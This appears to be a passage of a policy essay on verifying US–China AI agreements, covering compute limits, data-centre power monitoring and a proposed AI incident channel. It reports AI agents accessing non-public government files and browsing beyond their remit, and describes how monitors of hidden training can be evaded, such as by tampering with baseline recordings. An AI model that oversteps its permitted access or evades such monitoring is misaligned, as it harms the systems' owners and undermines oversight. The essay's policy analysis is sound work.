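The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better AI algorithms.

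The draft's terms are severe enough to forbid companies from repeating work they have already done. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is more than the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

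Scher and colleagues disagree with R Street largely about what to compare an agreement with. R Street compares a country that complies with one that cheats, and the country that complies does worse. Scher and colleagues compare an imperfect agreement with a race that might kill everyone, and even a country that cheats may be better off with the agreement than in the race. Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous in ordinary ways, like cars or chemicals, has good reason to side with R Street, but a reader who accepts the 10 per cent figure will tolerate a lot of uncertainty about Chinese compliance.

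*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes something less drastic, a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman argues that the two governments do not have to trust each other, but each needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Whether they can have that confidence depends on what they have promised.

### Incident notices

If one government promises to warn the other of AI incidents, most of the evidence of whether it kept the promise is in company records, such as an AI agent's activity logs and messages between engineers. The other government will find out about some incidents anyway, because its own hospitals or banks are the victims. But it has almost no way to find out that an AI agent escaped if a company stopped the agent before it did any damage abroad.

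Even the government making the promise may not have the records needed to check compliance. In the United States, bills that would make AI developers report incidents to the federal government have stalled in Congress, according to "Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco", an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. In China, some agencies that oversee AI lack technical skills, and many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

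Inspectors who read those logs would see customers' data and the security flaws that let the agent escape, so neither government is likely to let the other's officials read them. The most practical check is a whistleblower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but dependent on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who told Washington about an unreported escape would also risk prosecution for revealing state secrets. There is therefore no mature way to check compliance for near misses.

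### Shared test methods

An exchange of test methods is much easier to check. If American officials give China a test for whether a model helps users make biological weapons, Chinese engineers can run it on their own models and see whether it works, so neither side needs an inspector. A government could keep its best tests to itself, but the other would still have the ones it received.

Claims about results are harder to check. A company could test a safe version of its model and release a different one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says one of the claims engineers want to be able to prove is that a data centre is running the same model that passed the test. Amodo builds equipment for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest. One method is to repeat a sample of the data centre's work on a separate computer and compare the answers, but that computer needs a copy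 of the model, which is the company's most valuable secret. Amodo was building a pilot of such a system in 2026.

Both governments also need people who can run the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still lacks an agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Washington has one in the Commerce Department, but its annual budget is only $15 million, while its British counterpart gets almost $90 million, according to Delo. These limits are reasons to expect the exchange to be slow, but they don't suggest that either government would be dishonest.

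### Human authorisation of strikes

The promise to keep humans involved in major military actions is the hardest to check. The evidence would be recorded orders, weapons software settings and the times when officers approved targets. Only the armed forces have these records, and they can alter them. An inspector who saw them would also learn how quickly the other side can strike and how it chooses targets, which any military would be extremely reluctant to reveal.

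The records might not prove compliance anyway. A log can show how quickly an officer approved a target, but not whether the officer thought about it. A drone may also have a software setting that determines whether it needs approval to attack. If its crew can change that setting in a moment, an inspection would reveal little about how the drone is later used in battle.

The methods researchers are developing for verifying AI agreements mostly don't apply here. Baker and colleagues, for example, cover work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, whereas a small processor can guide a drone. The two armed forces could explain their rules to each other or let observers watch an exercise. This might reduce misunderstandings, but it would not prove what either would do in a war.

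### Training in known data centres

Most of the technical research is about limits on large training runs. In a non-peer-reviewed working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues say that inspectors have to check what known data centres are doing and make sure that there are no hidden ones.

The paper describes six sources of evidence for both parts, which could back each other up. They are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Methods that rely on people need the least preparation. A government could probably get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

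Power meters are attractive because inspectors can attach them outside the computer and don't have to trust its owner. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls at the same pace. When a data centre is only answering users' questions, its power use has no such regular rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method of following this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter taking two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding they tried, only varying the amount of work in each step very widely worked, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs. In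 small experiments, training hidden this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computing.

These results are encouraging, but the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also leaves open the question of how tightly such sensors can limit the amount of hidden computing.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used 23.4 hours of real measurements from a sensor on the power cable, though only for a single chip running a small model. Kimpson's software learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

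The weak point was the recording of permitted work. The software used about 28 minutes of that recording to set how unusual a signal had to be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to those 28 minutes, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no warning. Inspectors testing the software with ordinary training would not have noticed the problem, because it still detected that kind. An operator who can tamper with the first half hour of an inspection could therefore defeat the rest.

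Inspectors could also see too much. A data centre holds model files, training code and customers' data, and an American company would not want Chinese inspectors to see any of it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a mathematical fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but an auditor can later pick one and demand that the data behind it be sent to a secure facility for checking. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, and they think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

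The methods vary a lot in how close they are to use:

- **Guarding the gates.** Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think inspectors from both sides could be monitoring the entrances of data centres within two years, to stop anyone from removing chips. American and Soviet inspectors did this at missile plants.
- **Sensors and network devices.** Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing them on racks of H100s against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures, according to Amodo.
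- **Mathematical proof of how a company trained a model.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this still requires research and development.
- **Shared control, in which several governments must approve a training run before the chips will start.** The same paper found no prototype.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, says rules on data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That seems plausible for data centres that inspectors know about. R Street's claim that compliant and cheating programmes look the same is therefore too strong, but for now it is closer than the optimistic research to what governments can check.

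### Computing power as tonnage

A government that wanted to cheat would use a hidden data centre, if it could, rather than a monitored one. The chance of detection therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can find hidden chips, and that chance determines whether interest alone can sustain a limit.

Chips are easier to count than algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and examines where their enforcement would fail. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest are probably traceable too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips should be easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces nearly all the advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is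 the only maker of the machines that print them.

An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, so inspectors can usually find it in satellite images. A site with 1,000 has the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below 10,000 chips, and that sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 could escape notice if a government hid them. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study that used public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

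Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit at that rate.

| H100s at the hidden site | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
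|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A training limit of 10²⁴ operations would be very hard to enforce, because a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed it in a month. Scher and colleagues therefore want to monitor every group of more than 16 chips, since 16 chips, each running at the same speed, would take about five years to reach that limit. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to enforce, because a violator would need something like 100,000 chips in one place, but it would allow training much more powerful models than Scher and colleagues think safe.

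Computing power also becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability over time, whereas a 35,000-ton battleship was still formidable ten years later. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years. The hidden site with 10,000 chips could then train it in under four months instead of eight years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

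China's own chips are also hard to count. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that US production in 2026 will equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while the Chinese company Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. It seems outsiders can estimate China's much smaller output, but the low and high estimates differ by the equivalent of 98,000 B300s, each more powerful than an H100. That difference would fill at least nine sites of the size that satellites can find. American export controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips, and foreign suppliers cannot help count those.

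The imbalance would make some limits harder to negotiate. Japan came to resent a naval treaty that limited it to 60 per cent of the American tonnage, and China is unlikely to agree to a permanent share based on 1 or 2 per cent of American production. A limit on the size of each training run would avoid this problem because it would be the same for both countries, but it would mainly restrict American companies, as the NIPP paper warns.

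So computing power can do part of what tonnage did. By measuring it, the two governments can learn roughly how much each has and whether a very large project is under way. They cannot yet detect a training run on a thousand hidden chips this way, and the measure has to be adjusted every year to stay meaningful. R Street is wrong that AI has nothing to count, but right that a low limit would be easy to break in secret.

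### Promises that need no inspectors

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that the September 2026 agreements have no means of verification. This is not a major weakness for several of the promises under discussion, because neither government would gain by breaking them.

Some commitments could be checked by the other side. A test call would immediately show whether an incident line is open and staffed. A promise to explain accidents could be checked when the other side can already see the accident. If the two sides exchange test methods, each can try what it receives and stop sending its own if it gets nothing useful in return.

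The promise that a human will decide on any use of nuclear weapons is nearly as safe. The main risk is that a country afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike will make retaliation automatic. Soviet planners considered this in the 1980s but kept officers in charge. Outsiders could not check whether a country was keeping the promise, so it depends on each government continuing to see automation as a danger to itself.

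R Street's argument gives no reason to avoid signing promises of this kind, since a country that keeps them loses nothing if the other breaks them. The argument is much stronger against the rest, because each government could gain by concealing a near miss, letting its weapons fire without waiting for a person, or secretly training a more powerful model. Inspectors can't reliably detect any of these today, although large training runs are the most likely to become detectable.

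The two governments could work on verification before signing any limit. In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty came into force two years later. The United States and China could similarly run a joint trial of power meters at a data centre that does no secret work. Neither country would have to slow down, and the trial could reveal problems with the method before anyone relied on it.

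## What a working AI incident channel would need

Neither government would have to slow its AI industry to run an incident channel, and both have said they want one. If mutual interest can sustain any AI agreement without settled norms, it should be able to sustain this one. But Daily Sabah, citing several people familiar with the talks, reported that the channel was still not operating shortly before the Shenzhen summit and that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

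For a warning to get through, a developer has to notice that its AI has done something wrong and tell its own government. Officials then have to decide that the event is serious enough to report, write a message, and get it to someone in the other government who can tell it is genuine and knows what to do with it. The two governments have publicly settled almost none of this.

### Incidents in both countries

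On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August, but the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days after the event. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the model had been in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that the company had no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

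Chinese companies have had problems too. In October a group of investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Tencent's AI division admitted that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways. It said the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination.

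The Tencent case seems less serious than the Australian one, since nobody reported that the agents had opened private files. But outsiders found the Tencent case, whereas OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, whose report Khaleej Times published, that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already weak abroad. The public record therefore probably makes American companies look more accident-prone, relative to Chinese ones, than they are. Either government could have to explain an escaped agent, so each has some reason to want the other to listen.

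### From the event to the government

Neither government has publicly promised to make developers look for escaped agents or keep records of what their agents do. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) considers this the main difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which work around the clock to exchange notices about missiles and arms control. Each government knows what its own missiles are doing, so it can report on them. But private companies hold the most advanced AI, and some of the recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported themselves.

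A developer can miss an incident even when no one is hiding it. A large training exercise may involve thousands of agents, each taking many small actions, and engineers cannot read them all. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare access for at least 44 days, and for up to 74 if it found out at the end of August. The victim may notice sooner. A channel that carried only self-reported incidents would miss such cases, so each government should also be able to ask the other whether it recognises an intrusion.

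The developer then has to tell its government, but no federal law requires American companies to do so. California's law gives large developers 15 days after discovering an incident to file most reports. Its definition of a critical incident mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare case. A company may also want its lawyers to establish exactly what happened before it tells anyone, which is sensible for the company but delays the report.

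Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand frontier AI mostly work for companies, universities and safety groups, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. A company's first report may therefore reach an official who cannot tell whether it is cause for alarm.

### When to warn

American officials have described the threshold for notification in at least two ways. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent proposed in September that the notices cover AI incidents that could affect national security. In November, according to EconoTimes, he spoke of a serious incident involving the notifying government's own models. A theft from a Chinese toy company by an American AI agent might be serious without affecting national security. The November version would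 be hard to apply to the Tencent case, because the company said it was testing other developers' models. If one of those was American, it is unclear which government would have to give the warning.

Governments have had to define a reportable accident before. On 30 September 1971, Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on accidents involving nuclear weapons. In April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation two days later. That September, states meeting in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which deals mainly with civilian accidents. The United States and China are both parties to it.

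| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | A "serious" incident, by Bessent's account |
| Timing | Immediately | "Forthwith" | Promptly, by Bessent's account |
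| Required contents | None listed | Eight items, including time, place, cause and likely development | Not public |
| Route | Mainly the Moscow-Washington hotline | Contact points, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Not public |
| Use of the information | Not covered | Unrestricted, unless the sender gives it in confidence | Not public |

The convention applies to accidents involving a state's own facilities and those of any person or company under its jurisdiction or control. Under that wording, China would owe the warning in the Tencent case because Tencent was running the agents, regardless of who had built the models. The wording would not cover a criminal in a third country who had downloaded a Chinese model, but Beijing would seldom know about that in time to give a warning.

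The 1971 agreement also requires advance notice of missile launches towards the other country, and these notices became routine. Much less is publicly known about how its emergency provisions have been used. In October 1986, an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda. The next day, Gorbachev sent Reagan a message saying there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. This is how such a warning should work, though it is not clear that Moscow sent it because of the agreement.

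The false alarm of November 1979 went less well. A training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack for several minutes. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter after the story reached the press. The 1971 agreement covered unidentified objects on warning systems, but it did not clearly cover a false attack shown by a government's own computers. AI could make the same gap more dangerous. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. Most definitions of an AI incident would exclude this case because no agent had escaped and no company had been hacked.

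The 1986 convention has a mixed record. Japan began sending the IAEA information on the day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify did not apply. A threshold based on harm gives the state that knows most about an accident wide discretion over whether to report it.

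Logogram, a newsletter by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, proposes a similar threshold for AI. An incident would have to endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would keep alerts infrequent but exclude the Medicare case, where the agent apparently did little damage. Xiao wants to cover much more, including unexpected behaviour by frontier models. Engineers see unexpected behaviour every day, so officials would need to narrow that category considerably.

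A better test for an urgent warning is probably whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. The 1971 agreement similarly requires each side to try to prevent its actions in unexplained nuclear incidents from being misinterpreted. An AI agent inside a foreign government's computers would warrant an urgent warning even if it had broken nothing. Other events could go into a routine monthly report.

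### The message and the reply

There is no public template for an AI alert. An alert would need to include at least the time of the event, the systems affected, the internet addresses and accounts the agent used, and whether the agent was still running. With those details, the other side could search its own logs and check part of the account. Logogram would restrict messages to technical facts and leave blame to other channels.

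Officials can misuse even a simple notification form. In June 2008 a nuclear power station at Krško in Slovenia leaked cooling water. The authorities notified neighbouring countries but used the wrong form, so the first notice Austria received described the event as an exercise. The leak was minor, but a similar mistake in a notice about an AI agent in a power grid could delay the recipient's response by several hours.

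The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the Norwegian coast and reported a possible missile. Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket was a scientific one, and Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

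Logogram suggests that the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receive AI alerts for the United States, and that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration receive them for China. The diplomats would know how to deal with the other government. CAISI is the main federal contact for AI developers, and the Cyberspace Administration reviews many Chinese models before release, so their staff could judge a technical report. The proposal does not use a military channel because Beijing has often cut off military contacts during political disputes.

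But the armed forces also use AI. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI-controlled Chinese drone fired at an American ship, each government would have to know which line the other would use. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence channels for physical military incidents and leaving the rest to the AI dialogue. The defence phone line is currently too slow for this, because a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Logogram.

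Officials receiving an alert would need to know that it came from the other government. When Washington and Moscow opened their hotline, each supplied coding tapes through its embassy in the other's capital, and operators sent test messages every hour. AI makes authentication harder because software can now imitate an official's voice or writing. An AI agent that had broken into a government network might be able to send a false alert from it. The two sides would need encrypted equipment on a separate network and a way to confirm a message through a second route, such as an embassy, but no such arrangement is public.

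A reply should be quick and easy to give. The recipient could first confirm only that the message had arrived, then send technical questions and leave any political response until later. The 1986 convention requires states to respond promptly to requests for further information, as far as reasonably practicable. Without a similar rule, an American official who heard nothing back would not know whether Beijing was investigating, ignoring the message or preparing to retaliate.

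The hardest of these questions may be what the recipient is allowed to do with the information. An alert may reveal a software flaw that others have not yet fixed. Chinese rules require companies to report such flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The American researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in 2023 that the ministry shares them with an agency connected to Chinese intelligence. American agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them. Each government therefore has good reason to expect the other to exploit what it learns. A promise to use alerts only for defence would be worth having but almost impossible to check.

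### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

Suppose the agent had opened files on a Chinese government health portal, and a channel with a 24-hour deadline had been open since the spring. The 24 hours would start when the American government learned of the incident.

On 18 June the channel goes unused because neither OpenAI nor Washington knows about the intrusion. If the portal's operators notice it, Chinese rules on serious cyber incidents require a report within hours, and Beijing then sees unexplained access from American servers. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would assure the other in such a case that a deliberate attack was not under way. Washington could not have given that assurance in June. It could truthfully have said only that it knew nothing and would ask the companies.

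That answer would sound evasive, but the inquiry might still be the most useful thing the channel did. American officials could give OpenAI the time and the portal's address, and its engineers could search for them and might find in June what they actually found in August.

If Beijing noticed nothing, the first chance to warn it would have come in August. If OpenAI had told Washington the day it found out, Beijing would have had the warning 45 to 75 days after the event. If OpenAI had waited until 10 September, the warning would have arrived on 11 September, a day after Canberra actually heard. A fast line between governments would therefore have saved at most about 39 days, and only if OpenAI had reported promptly. Most of the delay was in detection, which the channel would not change unless Beijing asked.

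American officials would also have had to decide whether to warn at all. On 10 September they were preparing for talks in New York and for Xi's state visit, and some would have been tempted to delay an embarrassing admission until afterwards. The threshold would have given them an excuse, because they could have said that the agent had taken no patient records and that the event was not serious. A norm of warning about unauthorised access to government systems would have made this excuse harder to use, while an interest in good relations that month might have favoured either warning or waiting.

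If Washington had sent the message, Beijing could have compared the addresses with its own logs, fixed the vulnerability, and ruled out some worse explanations. Beijing might still have suspected American intelligence, but a volunteered warning whose details match the victim's own records is more convincing than a denial made after the victim has complained.

In the reverse case, if Tencent's agents had entered an American government site, the company would have had to report to authorities who can punish it severely, and Beijing would have had to admit a failure by one of China's best-known firms. Tencent commented on the map-app case after outsiders had published their findings, which suggests that Washington might often learn of Chinese incidents from the press before hearing from Beijing.

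### Objections to the channel

If the two sides exchange many trivial alerts, officials will stop reading them carefully. Separating urgent warnings from routine reports would reduce this problem. A false alarm during a crisis could do real damage, but silence is also dangerous, because an AI agent could reach a network connected to military or nuclear systems. Al-Sayed points out that American policy leaves open a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks. A sender should therefore be able to warn before it is certain and correct the message later, as long as it makes clear what it does not yet know.

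An incident report could leak the vulnerability that an AI agent exploited. To prevent this, the developer could fix the flaw before reporting the incident, or describe what the agent did without explaining how it got in. But a vague message is less useful to the recipient and easier to disbelieve, and the victim may need the technical details to remove the agent. The two governments could agree to report the incident immediately and send details of the flaw after it is fixed. This would work for most incidents, but not for an ongoing attack through an unfixed flaw.

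A government could use a warning as cover by breaking into a rival's power grid on purpose and then reporting an escaped agent. Logogram would send clearly hostile incidents through other channels, but that does not help when the recipient cannot tell whether an incident was hostile. A better answer is that the recipient does not have to believe the warning. It can still disconnect its systems, ask for records and retaliate if the story proves false. Governments already deny hacking each other, so a false report would give them only a slightly better lie, and it would commit them to stopping the supposed accident. It could still gain the attacker a few valuable hours at the start of a war, so no commander should treat an alert as a reason to lower defences.

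Beijing left American calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and it could do so again. A written message to a duty office is harder to refuse than a call between leaders, because a clerk can receive it without seeming to make a concession. It also informs Beijing even if Beijing does not reply. Regular use would help too, because each side would notice before a crisis if the other had stopped taking part. China's leaders could still close the channel over Taiwan, but they would lose warnings they might need.

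Al-Sayed raises a different problem, that notices between governments can distract from the responsibility of the company that caused the incident. Washington might even protect a careless developer to avoid embarrassment in front of Beijing. This is a good argument for also requiring companies to report to a domestic regulator. Washington would still have reason to inform Beijing, since a foreign government that suspects an attack needs an explanation long before any regulator finishes its work.

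### Starting with named contact points

The emergency contacts that Xiao proposes would be simpler to set up than a full channel and could later become more formal. The governments could begin by exchanging a short list of offices, telephone numbers and deputies, without first agreeing on what counts as an incident.

The UN's directory of contact points for cyber incidents is a recent precedent. It opened in 2024, after UN members, including the United States and China, agreed by consensus to create it. Participating countries name diplomatic and technical contacts, and the UN sends messages to test whether they respond. A bilateral list for AI could copy most of this.

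Contact points would be clearly better than relying on Bessent and He Lifeng. Senior officials are busy, travel often and eventually leave office, and neither man can be expected to interpret an AI agent's activity log in the middle of the night. But a duty officer can do little without authority, so each contact would need permission to acknowledge an alert and ask technical questions without waiting for a minister. The list of contacts should name offices as well as people, or it will be out of date within a year.

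The contacts could then practise on cases like the Medicare one. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue whose functions include shared definitions and reviews after incidents, and working through real events would help with both. American and Chinese officials could each say whether they would have sent a warning, and compare their reasons. If they disagreed about half the cases, they would find out before a crisis and know which parts of the definition to negotiate.

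The governments might start this way and go no further. A list of names creates no duty to warn and doesn't let officials see what is happening inside a company. To avoid stalling there, the governments could set a date for the first test message and another for agreeing on a threshold, perhaps at the G20 summit in Miami. Either government could publish the result of the test without revealing anything about its AI.
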